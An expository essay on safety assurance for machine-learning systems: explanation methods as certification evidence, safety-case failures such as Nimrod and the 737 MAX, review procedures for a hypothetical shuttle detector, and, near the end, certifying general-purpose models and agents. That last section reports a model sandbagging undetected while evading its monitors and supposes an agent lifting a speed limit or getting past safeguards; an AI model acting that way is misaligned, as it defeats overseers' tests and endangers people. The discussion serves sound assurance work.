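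Input attributions score parts of one input, so they reveal little about a dataset. Influence functions, a related technique, score training examples instead, by estimating how the error on one case would change if a particular example were given slightly more weight. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) applies them to a network that predicts when an intensive-care patient can come off a mechanical ventilator. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long puts the patient at risk of pneumonia.

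The network scored 0.923 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The best interpretable model, logistic regression, scored 0.827. This comparison belongs in the safety case because it is the reason for accepting an opaque model.

The team was unsure whether to train on patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours. It trained one version of the network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the versions disagreed. The version trained without them correctly predicted that this patient still needed the ventilator. Of the 15 training examples that most harmed the other version's prediction, three were patients who had needed the tube again, and the team left the whole group out.

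That may have been the right decision, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from one patient, chosen because the versions disagreed, and three out of 15 means little unless we know how common such patients were in the training data. Overall accuracy differed only slightly between the versions. An assessor would learn more by comparing their errors on many patients whose tubes came out too early, since the safety requirement is meant to protect those patients.

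### The features

ISO 21448 recommends analysing how interpretable learned software is, to show that its decisions depend on relevant data and not on accidental features of the dataset. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) note in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* that developers can make this analysis a pass-or-fail condition. (XAI, or "explainable AI", is research on explanation methods.) Of the six claims, attributions seem most suitable for the claim that decisions depend on relevant data.

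Jia and colleagues used an attribution method called DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity on a given input with its activity on a reference input. Averaged over the whole dataset, scores were highest for the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen supply, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures, and close to zero for age, gender and ethnicity. Clinicians and the medical literature supported the ranking.

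Their agreement is reassuring, but the scores have another possible explanation. Doctors choose the ventilator's mode, and they may switch to one that suits spontaneous breathing because they already think the patient is nearly ready. A network that had only learned to recognise this switch would also give the mode a high score, but it would add nothing to the doctors' judgement.

The study's counterfactual explanations, which are altered inputs that reverse the output, strengthen this suspicion. The software produced three for one patient, and all three changed the ventilator's mode and added a successful breathing trial, a test doctors run when considering whether to remove the tube. Jia and colleagues take these as a sign of robustness because each makes at least five changes to the input, but a smaller set of changes might also reverse the prediction. They accept that one patient isn't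 enough to show robustness, and that their evidence as a whole doesn't justify using the network on patients.

For the shuttle, DI-7 establishes that stripes shouldn't matter. An attribution map can suggest that they do, and the kerbside trial can then measure their effect.

### The failure rate

Only tests measure a failure rate, but they don't determine what rate is acceptable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been converted into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but still need a driver to take over on request. An applicant could therefore pass a test against a limit that nobody has justified. For the shuttle, the limit in R2 comes from the hazard analysis and is based on an assumed rate of one pedestrian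 in the path per hour.

Ten thousand attribution maps that neatly outline pedestrians wouldn't reduce the number of encounters needed for R2, 150,000, by any calculable amount. But attributions can weaken a test result. Suppose 90% of the test encounters took place at crossings, and maps and edited pictures then show that the detector relies on the stripes. The result no longer applies to the rest of the route, because the side claim that the encounters were representative has failed.

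### One particular failure

Suppose the shuttle fails to slow for a man carrying a ladder, and he jumps clear. The log shows that the detector returned no box. The design record shows that this was a breach, because DI-7 covers people carrying things. The hazard analysis lists possible causes and the safeguards that should have limited the danger, but none of the three explains why the network missed him.

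An attribution map might highlight the ladder, but Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, give two reasons why an investigator needs more. First, most explanations of neural networks are "post-hoc rationalisation", reconstructed without following the process that made the decision, so they can fit the observed behaviour and still have little to do with the fault. Second, a map covers only how the network used this picture, not how training made it behave that way. The investigator needs to know about the training because it may suggest where else the detector will make the same mistake.

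The engineers can replay the recording with the ladder edited out. If the box appears, the ladder probably contributed, provided the editing changed nothing else. They can then search the training pictures for people with long objects. If every ladder in the training pictures leans against a wall with nobody near it, the engineers have a plausible cause in training and can predict that the detector will also miss people carrying planks.

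The table compares the evidence for all six claims.

| Claim | Design records | Hazard analysis | Tests | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose is right | State the purpose and the reasons for people to judge | Can expose omissions | Measure only against the stated purpose | No help |
| The analysis covers the hazards | Supply assumptions and known limits to check against | Main evidence, but can't prove that the list is complete | Can reveal new hazards during trials | Can suggest a hazard, such as a shortcut |
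| The data are adequate | State the data's origin, contents and labelling rules | Identifies the conditions the data must cover | Measure performance in each condition | Little help; influence functions can point to doubtful training examples |
| The network relies on sensible features | State which features should matter | Identifies which shortcuts would be dangerous | Measure the effect of changing a suspected feature | Suggest features to test, but can't rule out others |
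| Failures are rare enough | State the conditions in which the limit applies | Sets the limit | Main evidence, for the version and conditions tested | Can cast doubt on a test, but can't supply a rate |
| The engineers can explain a particular failure | Show whether the system broke a requirement | Lists possible causes and safeguards | Can confirm a cause by replaying the case with one change | Suggest where to look |

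### Cause and effect in ISO/PAS 8800

In this comparison, attributions mostly point to possible problems for other methods to check. Some researchers go further and argue that even accurate attributions are the wrong kind of evidence for parts of the safety standards. Their argument depends on a few clauses of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024).

Clause 6.7.1 describes a causal chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, which causes an AI error that can spread through the AI system. On the shuttle, the triggering condition might be low sun, and the insufficiency might be the network's weakness with backlit people. The error would be a missing box, so the control software wouldn't brake. Clauses 13.3.1 to 13.3.3 require a safety analysis that identifies the errors, faults and insufficiencies in such chains.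 UL, a company that certifies products, interprets the chain as a way to find the root causes of insufficiencies.

The idea of a triggering condition comes from ISO 21448, which covers systems with complex sensors. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge, didn't need that standard, but the shuttle does because it has a camera. The clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 may change, since ISO moved the document to the "to be revised" stage in February 2026.

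### The rubric of Priyadershi and colleagues

Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Output Type Before Quality* that SHAP produces a ranked list of features. The list doesn't show what causes what, so making it more accurate cannot turn it into the cause-and-effect chain that clause 6.7.1 describes. They call this mismatch the evidence-type gap and have designed a rubric to find where it occurs.

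The rubric has 19 criteria, which they derived from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262. The criteria cover seven stages, from hazard identification to incident investigation. The rubric scores six classes of method:

- SHAP
- Grad-CAM
- counterfactual explanations
- structural causal models, which are graphs with arrows from causes to effects and a rule for calculating each effect
- causal tracing, which looks for the source of an effect
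- chain-of-causation traces, which are short written reasons that some driving models produce along with a planned path

A method gets 2 points if its type of output satisfies a criterion, 1 if it does so partly and 0 if it can't. The gap at each stage is

(best score of a causal method − best score of a non-causal method) / maximum score

Hazard identification has four criteria, worth 8 points in total: a directed chain of cause and effect, a measured size for each effect, control of confounding (a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the effect), and a list of triggering conditions. Structural causal models score all 8 points. The best non-causal method, counterfactual explanations, scores 3, a gap of 5 points, or 62.5% of the maximum.

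Priyadershi and colleagues consider causal methods necessary at a stage if the gap between the best causal and best non-causal methods is at least 30%. Three stages qualify, including incident investigation and data management, which have gaps of 50% each. At the other four stages, the best non-causal method does at least as well as the best causal one. The same three would qualify with any threshold up to 50%, and their gaps stay above 30% if any single score changes by one point.

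The scores are based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, which has three levels. Questions at the lowest level are about what seeing one thing suggests about another. Those at the middle level are about what would happen if somebody changed something, and those at the top are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, SHAP works at the lowest level and can't be used to answer questions at the other two.

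The rubric doesn't measure accuracy. A causal model with every arrow reversed would still score 8. Priyadershi and colleagues state that the right type of output is necessary but not sufficient.

### The pilot on driving clips

They also tried three of the methods on a model that plans a car's path from camera footage and writes reasons for the plan. They used 1,996 real driving clips and 77,844 disturbed copies, 39 for each clip. The copies covered seven types of disturbance at several strengths: brightness, darkness, noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor.

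SHAP explained a separate statistical model that predicted how far the planned path would shift, rather than the driving model itself. In the pilot, SHAP ranked the active disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of the matched silent failures, in which the end of the path moved by more than a metre but the written reasons stayed the same. The statistical model had an R² of only 0.119, so it accounted for about 12% of the variation in the shift. Even a flawless explanation of such a weak model would reveal little about the driving model, and SHAP's success rate might have been much higher or lower with a better statistical model.

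The structural causal model included a causal path from the disturbance to the shift for three of the seven disturbance types (brightness, darkness and noise). A less strict statistical threshold added fog. A simple comparison of the planned paths before and after each disturbance showed effects for all seven. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute the missing causal paths to a limitation of their statistical test rather than to an absence of effects. Their attempt to identify the disturbance from its later consequences was right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common type.

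In one of the silent failures, added brightness shifted the planned path by 32 metres as the car slowly approached a stop signal. SHAP ranked brightness eighth. The causal model's data included the disturbance's label, but the anomaly it detected pointed to a symptom instead of the cause.

The before-and-after comparison seems to be causal evidence, although Priyadershi and colleagues describe it as correlational. They added the disturbances themselves to copies of the same clips, so any difference shows the effect of changing only the input. That places the comparison on the middle rung of Pearl's ladder, intervention. The pilot's best causal evidence thus came from an ordinary experiment rather than an explanation method. An assessor can ask for the same experiment on the shuttle, although it covers only disturbances that engineers have thought of, and fog added by software may differ from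 real fog.

### Do the standards require causal explanations?

The rubric is right that a ranked list isn't a chain of cause and effect, so SHAP scores can't replace a hazard analysis. The conclusion that explanation methods must be causal at three stages is harder to defend.

An applicant can get the chain without an explanation method. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* recommends several methods for safety analysis, including fault trees, FMEA, STPA and Bayesian networks. The rubric scores none of these except Bayesian networks, which resemble the structural causal models. But a fault tree consists of directed paths from causes to an accident, and the shuttle's engineers could draw the path from low sun to a missing box without computing any attributions. Tests would then measure how often it occurs.

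The rubric also depends on what "causal" means. Priyadershi and colleagues take the standards to require causal evidence in Pearl's sense, including evidence of what would happen after an intervention. They say that this is their interpretation and that other readings would give criteria that favour causal methods less. The contents list in ISO's document gives some support to a looser reading. The chain appears in a clause on context and "basic concepts", so an engineer could reasonably take it as a description of how failures develop.

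Changing one score at a time doesn't test this choice, because a looser reading would affect several criteria at once. If it added one point on each of three criteria, the best non-causal score at hazard identification would rise from 3 to 6, and the gap would be (8 − 6)/8 = 25%, below the threshold.

The treatment of SHAP is also too simple. As Janzing and colleagues argued, filling in missing inputs independently of the known ones amounts to intervening on the program. This version of SHAP runs the model on changed inputs, so it isn't purely a matter of association. It still can't supply the whole chain, because changing the pixels in a picture isn't the same as changing the weather, and a score that averages many such changes doesn't show what any one of them would do. SHAP probably deserves its 0 for a directed chain, but because of the form of its output rather than a general inability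 to intervene.

The four researchers, all NVIDIA employees, also scored the methods themselves. They plan to have outside raters score the rubric without seeing one another's answers, and have promised to downgrade any verdict the raters dispute. Until then, an assessor can use the rubric to check whether a piece of evidence has the right form, but shouldn't reject an application because it lacks a causal explanation method.

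### The case for certifying by explanation

Vinuesa and colleagues defend a much larger role for explanations. They contrast "trust by performance", which depends on test results, with "trust by understanding", which adds evidence about why a model behaves as it does. They use the analogy of inspecting a structure. Rare events seldom appear in training data, so good average results can hide a dangerous weakness. A model that has learned the real mechanism is more likely to cope with a new situation. A record of its reasons would also help establish who was liable after an accident.

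The framework has three parts. Experts compare explanations with physical laws and other established knowledge, engineers observe how the explanations change under unusual conditions, and inconsistent explanations serve as a warning of model uncertainty.

The criticism of testing is fair, because however many encounters the shuttle completes, none will include a type of scooter that goes on sale next year. The newsgroup classifier did well on held-out posts even though it relied on a shortcut, which people found by reading explanations. If an attribution method exposes even one such shortcut in the shuttle's detector, it may prevent accidents that the planned tests would not.

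Attribution methods still need to be tested on known cases, as an inspector can test ultrasound equipment on metal with known cracks before using it on a structure. The trial with the orange squares is one such test, and Vinuesa and colleagues themselves want rigorous validation of explanations. Their approach is most convincing where physics supplies an independent standard. An airflow model that creates air from nothing is wrong however well it does in tests, but no physical law determines which pixels should identify a pedestrian.

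### What people who know certification think

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on AI certification and explanation methods between January and March 2024. The experts fell into two main groups. Some expected explanations to have little influence on certification, because limits on measured performance would be enough or because the methods could never be reliable enough in complex applications. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, wanted them included as one small piece of evidence alongside tests and formal verification.

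The two groups disagreed less about development. Interviewees had used explanation methods to find errors in models and to understand their data. They also described failed projects in which the intended readers couldn't understand the explanations or had no time to study them. SHAP was popular, even among people who doubted its reliability, because it is free and easy to use. Almost all interviewees thought nobody could truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies.

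All the interviewees came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and Fresz and colleagues recruited them through their own contacts. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the problems practitioners face than of how widely certifiers hold each opinion. Still, the division matches the table. An explanation that reveals a shortcut is useful even if the method often misses shortcuts, but one that reveals none is reassuring only if the method rarely misses them.

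Two interviewees raised a more basic problem. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, but they have no process for checking whether it is true. Even an honest manufacturer may unknowingly submit a false explanation. Either the manufacturer has to guarantee that the explanation is correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible with present methods, or the certifier has to examine how the manufacturer produced it. A certifier who takes evidence on trust may also accept a hazard analysis copied from another vehicle, or a design record written after the design was finished.

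## Checking whether the documents can be believed

A safety file can look complete and be internally consistent but still be wrong. Investigators have described two such failures in aviation in detail. In one, the engineers never finished the analysis, and in the other they finished it without testing the things that would confuse the pilots.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. The fire most likely started when fuel overflowed during refuelling and met a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, and *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that careful work on that safety case would have prevented the loss.

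Three organisations failed to deal with the fire hazard, H73, according to the inquiry's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. BAE deliberately didn't tell its customer how much it had left undone. A team at the Ministry of Defence then rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

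The mistaken assumption was that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. A long record is evidence only about the aircraft as it was built and used at the time. Engineers had added a permanent refuelling system in about 1989, and the air force had used the ageing fleet more heavily since the late 1990s. The record wasn't reassuring either, because an earlier military inquiry found that the ministry had failed to fully recognise the risk from fuel leaks for around two decades, as FlightGlobal reported.

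A reviewer could have exposed the problem by reading BAE's reports. Because 40% of the hazards were "Open", a random sample of ten would have included at least one open hazard more than 99% of the time. Looking inside the aircraft would also have helped. According to Army Technology, the officer who had led the ministry's team told the inquest that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw".

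### The hazard assessment of MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up when it is already flying nose-high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the airflow. False readings triggered MCAS on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

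Boeing had considered this hazard. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the company rated unwanted MCAS activation "major", the second lowest of four categories. The rating determines how strict the safety requirements are. Boeing chose it on the assumption that pilots would quickly notice the movement and counteract it.

Boeing checked the assumption with pilots in a simulator. Its engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots felt the force on the controls and saw the nose drop. But the engineers didn't simulate the false sensor reading. In the accidents, that reading also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and made the captain's control column shake, which is a stall warning. On the first accident flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew failed to fully counter the last few.

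A different crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They switched off the electric trim, which moves the stabiliser, and landed safely, so recovery was possible. But the NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

Reading the file would probably not have exposed this error, because FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond promptly. Feeding the false reading into the simulator and letting every consequence follow would have exposed it. FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that, after the crashes, an advisory board reviewing the redesign also had Boeing explain in writing how its analysis working down from the whole aircraft fitted with its analysis working up from individual failures.

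The shuttle's engineers could repeat Boeing's mistake. To test whether the radar protects people the camera misses, they might delete the camera's detection boxes from a recording and confirm that the shuttle still brakes. That test would not show what happens when wet snow covers both sensors.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, criticised safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). A safety case starts with the claim that the system is acceptably safe, and the people writing it then look for support. This invites confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. An engineer who has to support the claim "the detector meets R2" will look for a test the detector passed. Leveson recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

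Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, makes much the same complaint, calling many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies. He recommends renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would argue that they had controlled the risks rather than that the system was safe. He also warns about GSN diagrams, some yards long, because people find complexity comforting. He still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

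Starting from hazards doesn't remove the bias. Boeing's engineers started from the right hazard, but they tested it in a form that made the pilots' task easier than it would be in service.

In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (2017), Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander describe a wider problem. They call safety work "probatively blind" when it makes people more confident but can't reveal much about how safe the system is. QinetiQ's signature is an extreme example, since an adviser who hasn't read the reports will sign whether they are good or bad.

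Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that a file is sound, and a reviewer then approves it. If the reviewer approves 98% of sound files and 95% of unsound ones, the chance rises only to 90.3%. If the reviewer approves just 20% of unsound files, it rises to 97.8%. An assessor can check any activity in the shuttle's file in a similar way by asking the team what result would have made them change the design. If nobody can name one, the activity deserves very little weight.

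### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Defenders of safety cases answer that the authors should put the doubts into the argument. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. For the shuttle's report of 150,000 encounters without a miss, the defeaters might include these:

- Against the claim: a security guard saw the shuttle fail to slow for someone in March.
- Against the evidence: the labels in the test data are wrong.
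- Against the inference: most of the encounters took place at crossings.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby make defeaters central to Assurance 2.0, a method they introduced in 2020. They also say each step of an argument should be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. If a step falls short of this, the author has to add the missing side claim and support it.

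The people who write and review the case record every defeater they can think of. They may refute each one with further evidence, change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt and explain why. Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished case to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

Including defeaters improves on a diagram that contains only support. It might not have saved the 737 MAX, because someone would still have had to think of "other alerts may distract the pilots". An applicant can also fill the file with defeaters that are easy to refute. An assessor should therefore check who raised each one, because nobody has seriously challenged the case if the engineers who built the detector wrote them all.

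Haddon-Cave quotes a similar point from Tim Kelly, the safety researcher at York. A safety case needs someone skilled enough to develop it and someone skilled enough to criticise its assumptions, and the critic is too often missing. These need to be different people, because an author who has spent a year on an argument will have trouble finding its flaws.

### How much evidence there is for safety cases

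There is little empirical evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson made this objection in 2011, and nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of similar systems with and without safety cases since then. In 2017 Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed over 50 sources for NASA and interviewed practitioners. They sorted the results into seven claimed benefits, with evidence and counter-evidence for each. Their review helps explain how safety cases might help, but it doesn't measure how much they do.

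Regulators mostly rely on experience. Safety cases became compulsory on British offshore platforms in 1992, after an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform and killed 167 people. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, written after the Nimrod inquiry to guide British military projects, defends the approach as widely regarded best practice. But it also acknowledges that many safety cases have collected evidence without connecting it to the claim it was meant to support.

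Accident statistics are unlikely to show soon whether safety cases reduce accidents. An industry that averages one major accident every five years has about a 14% chance of going ten years without one, even if its safety hasn't improved. A decade without a major accident after a new rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule worked. An inquiry that introduces safety cases also usually changes training, management and inspection, which makes it hard to tell which change reduced accidents.

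The Nimrod's bad safety case gave people a reason to stop looking for hazards. This is evidence that a bad safety case can be worse than none, though not evidence against good ones. For the shuttle, it is sensible to give the applicant no credit just for having a safety case, since its value is in showing the assessor where to check.

### Confidence scores

Some researchers want to give each claim a number for how much confidence it deserves and combine the numbers into a score for the whole case. This would let an assessor compare files and see which weak point matters most. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, also want to measure uncertainty throughout an AI system and manage it through the safety case. But while engineers can repeatedly measure some of the uncertainties listed there, such as the position of a nearby car, they can't do this for others, such as which hazards exist.

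The combined score depends heavily on how the assessor combines the numbers. Suppose the shuttle's top claim needs ten supporting claims to be true, and the assessor is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, confidence in all ten together is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 95%. If at most one can be false, it is 1 − 10 × 0.05, or 50%. The same ten judgements can support any score from 50% to 95%. An applicant could also raise the score by merging the ten claims into two vague ones.

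Averaging is worse, because a case with one unresolved fatal hazard could still get an excellent score. If nine claims are at 100% and one is at 0%, the average is 90% even though the top claim is false.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, written for NASA, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway found that the techniques could give implausible results, and that their inventors had usually tested them on an illustrative example rather than by experiment or against past cases. Bloomfield and Rushby don't think a single measure can express confidence, so they first ask whether the argument is logically sound and whether its authors have dealt with the defeaters. Probabilities can then help to weigh particular pieces of evidence.

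That order seems right. The shuttle's miss rate is measured, and the calculation behind it is known, so it belongs in the file as a number. A claim that the whole file is "93% convincing" has no such basis, and an assessor shouldn't set a pass mark for it.

### A review procedure

An assessor can't repeat all the applicant's work, but a few checks can reveal whether the rest deserves belief.

1. Pick hazards from the log and trace each to the raw results that closed it. Take every hazard that could kill someone and a random sample of the others, and don't announce the choice in advance.
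2. Pick raw results and trace them back to the claims they support. Results that lead to no claim may be the ones the applicant left out.
3. Compare the date of each document with the dates of the model versions. A report can't support a version that didn't exist when the test took place.
4. Rerun at least one test on the shuttle's own computer. The applicant should explain any difference in the boxes.
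5. Look for scenarios that aren't in the file. Walk the route, and ask the people who work there what they have seen.
6. Interview the engineers who made the choices, without their managers. Ask what they left out and why.

A larger sample is more likely to include a hazard that the applicant has wrongly closed. Suppose the log contains 60 hazards that aren't life-threatening, and six of them were wrongly closed. A random sample of 12 has a 75% chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of 20 has a 92% chance. If the assessor finds one bad closure, they should check many more hazards.

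Each check needs somebody to look beyond the paperwork. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told an earlier inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened on the ground.

### One faulty claim in the shuttle's file

Suppose the shuttle's safety case claims that network 4.2 completed 150,000 encounters without a miss and therefore meets R2. The test report, the hazard log and the argument all give the same number. (The figures here are illustrative.)

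The assessor begins with a hazard that could kill someone, the detector's failure to find a person lying or crouching in the path. The log lists this hazard as "closed" and cites the test report. The assessor searches the raw results for encounters with people in those positions and finds none, so the cited tests are not evidence that the hazard was resolved.

Next the assessor works back from the recordings to the report. The trial produced 150,340 recordings, 340 more than the report lists. The test software had marked the extra 340 "invalid" and dropped them. They all show people crouching, kneeling or lying down.

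The dates suggest that the cause is an outdated labelling guide. The guide was written in January, when DI-7 didn't define a person, and it told labellers to draw boxes round people who were standing or walking. In March the engineers corrected DI-7 to include people in any position, but nobody updated the guide. The trial did test the right version of the network, because the applicant froze version 4.2 in April and ran the trial in May.

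The assessor then reruns the detector on 500 of the counted recordings and all 340 of the dropped ones. On the 500, the detector produces the same boxes as before, so the applicant reported accurately what it had counted. On the 340, it misses 11 people. That makes 11 misses in 150,340 encounters, or about 7 in 100,000, while R2 allows 2 in 100,000. The true rate on the route may differ, since staff chose how often to crouch. But the detector has failed the test the applicant had planned, which allowed no misses.

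A walk along the route makes the problem more pressing, because gardeners kneel at the edge of the road to weed the flower beds and the file doesn't mention them. In an interview, the test engineer explains that the software automatically rejected the recordings because it couldn't match the detector's boxes to people who had no labels. She had noticed how many were rejected but thought the number too small to matter. Nobody had told her that the hazard team was relying on those cases.

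Nobody in this example lied, and a reviewer who compared only the finished documents would have found no contradiction between the three numbers. The applicant now has to reopen the hazard and correct the labels. If it retrains the network, the count of encounters starts again from zero.

### Competence, access and independence

QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE, but that separation did not help. According to the Haddon-Cave report, QinetiQ never clarified its role and sent an inadequately briefed representative to a critical meeting. An assessor needs enough knowledge to find problems as well as the independence to object to them.

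British nuclear regulation relies openly on such knowledge. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* helps inspectors form an opinion on whether a safety case meets the law, and most of its principles aren't themselves legal requirements. The work is also specialised. For the proposed UK HPR1000 reactor, one ONR assessor examined only the claims, arguments and evidence on internal hazards, building on two earlier stages of the assessment. The shuttle needs a smaller team, but one person rarely has all the necessary skills. The team should include someone who can run and probe a neural network, someone who understands braking and radar, and someone who knows how people behave on the site.

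The assessor's access determines which of the six checks are possible. The assessor needs the raw recordings (including rejected ones), the frozen weights, the shuttle's computer, the history of document changes, and time with the engineers. An applicant may reasonably ask for confidentiality or insist that the work be done on its premises. If the applicant will supply only summaries, the assessor can judge only whether they agree with each other, and should say so in the decision.

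Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check whether the evidence in AI safety cases is authentic, complete and consistent. This is the right task, but it is also the most expensive part of a review. If the applicant chooses and pays the assessor, a strict assessor may lose the next contract. The authority can reduce this pressure to be lenient by appointing the assessor itself, charging the applicant a fixed fee, and requiring the assessor to send it the full findings directly.

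Insiders should write the safety case, even though the assessor should be independent. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave therefore recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases, with a major role for maintainers and operators. According to his statement on the *Nimrod Review*, the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including one for an independent airworthiness authority. For the shuttle, the engineers and the site's staff should write the case together, and the assessor should have had no part in the design.

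## Assessing general-purpose models and agents

The shuttle's detector has one job, so DI-7 could define a person and R2 could set a miss rate. A general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write, translate, program and give advice, and its developer sells it to customers whose uses nobody has listed. An agent is such a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a company's email, so it can carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one.

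### A system with no single purpose

Safety engineers first decide what belongs to the system and what belongs to its surroundings. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that if this boundary is too tight, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too wide, the designer has to answer for things they can't control. The engineers then assess the system within a stated operational design domain (ODD), usually only for its intended use. Long argues that it isn't clear how to do any of this for a highly capable AI system.

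Suppose the shuttle's operator buys an agent that reads fault reports from the depot and books repairs. (Both the agent and the shuttle are hypothetical, and the agent's figures are illustrative.) The operator can write a useful design record for the agent. For example, an assessor could show that the agent had breached the requirement "The agent must never close a report about the brakes or the radar". A record for the underlying model is much harder to write, because the model's purpose would be something like "help users with their tasks" and its ODD would be almost any text in any language. A record that covered only intended use would also leave out everyone who sets out to misuse the model.

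The hazards can change after the developer has finished the model. Six months later, the operator might let the agent adjust the shuttles' speed limits to keep them on schedule. The agent could then lift the 8 km/h limit beside the pavement, even though the model's weights haven't changed. The developer never knew about the shuttles, and the operator's hazard analysis covered only repairs.

### Certifying each application

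An authority can leave the model alone and certify each use of it. The argument would run like this:

1. In this use, the model can affect the world only through certain channels.
2. The hazard analysis covers wrong outputs through those channels.
3. Tests of this version, with these tools, show that dangerous outputs are rare enough.
4. The application is therefore acceptably safe.

This works best when conventional software controls the channels. The depot's booking system could reject every request from the agent to close a brake report, just as the radar channel brakes regardless of the camera network's output.

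The claim about channels is the weakest premise. If the agent can run programs or browse the web, a single listed tool gives it a huge number of possible actions. As Lee and colleagues warned, a supplier can also update the model without notice, so the operator may be testing a model that keeps changing.

Some risks can also end up being no company's responsibility. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal for the most capable general-purpose models, calls for a safety case from the model's developer but not from companies that build products on the model. Certifying applications also doesn't stop someone from using the model directly to plan a cyberattack, because nobody applies for approval of that use.

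### Arguing that the model can't do it

The developer can instead make a claim about the model that holds for every user:

1. A particular harm requires a particular capability.
2. Any model with that capability could do a certain set of test tasks.
3. Evaluators tried hard to get this model to do the tasks, and it failed.
4. The model therefore can't cause the harm.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to predict what users will ask for. Its weakness is that failing a task in testing doesn't prove the model can't do it. If the model fails all of 300 attempts, its true success rate could still be 1 in 100, by the same calculation as for the shuttle's encounters. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts would then succeed about ten times. The model might also have succeeded with better tools or instructions.

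A model may fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. The setting was artificial, but the finding means an assessor can't treat a low score as proof of inability without asking how the evaluators ruled out deliberate failure.

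The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities also stops working once models gain them. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its plans for safety cases, it considered capability tests sufficient for severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because models of the time lacked the necessary capabilities. It expected that more capable models would need other arguments. Models have now reached that point in cybersecurity. OpenAI classes Astra as "Critical", meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

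### Arguing that the safeguards hold

Once a model has a dangerous capability, its developer has to argue that something else prevents the harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires this at two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a "Critical" one needs them during development as well. The argument is:

1. The model has the capability.
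2. Every route from the capability to serious harm passes through at least one safeguard.
3. Testers at least as skilled and persistent as real attackers rarely got past the safeguards.
4. The remaining risk is acceptable.

The comparison between testers and real attackers is hard to defend, because a red team (people or models who attack a system to find its weaknesses) has weeks to look for an attack and the public has years. With an agent, the model itself may try to get past the safeguards. Adding layers of safeguards helps less if one trick can defeat them all, just as shared causes of failure weakened the shuttle's two channels.

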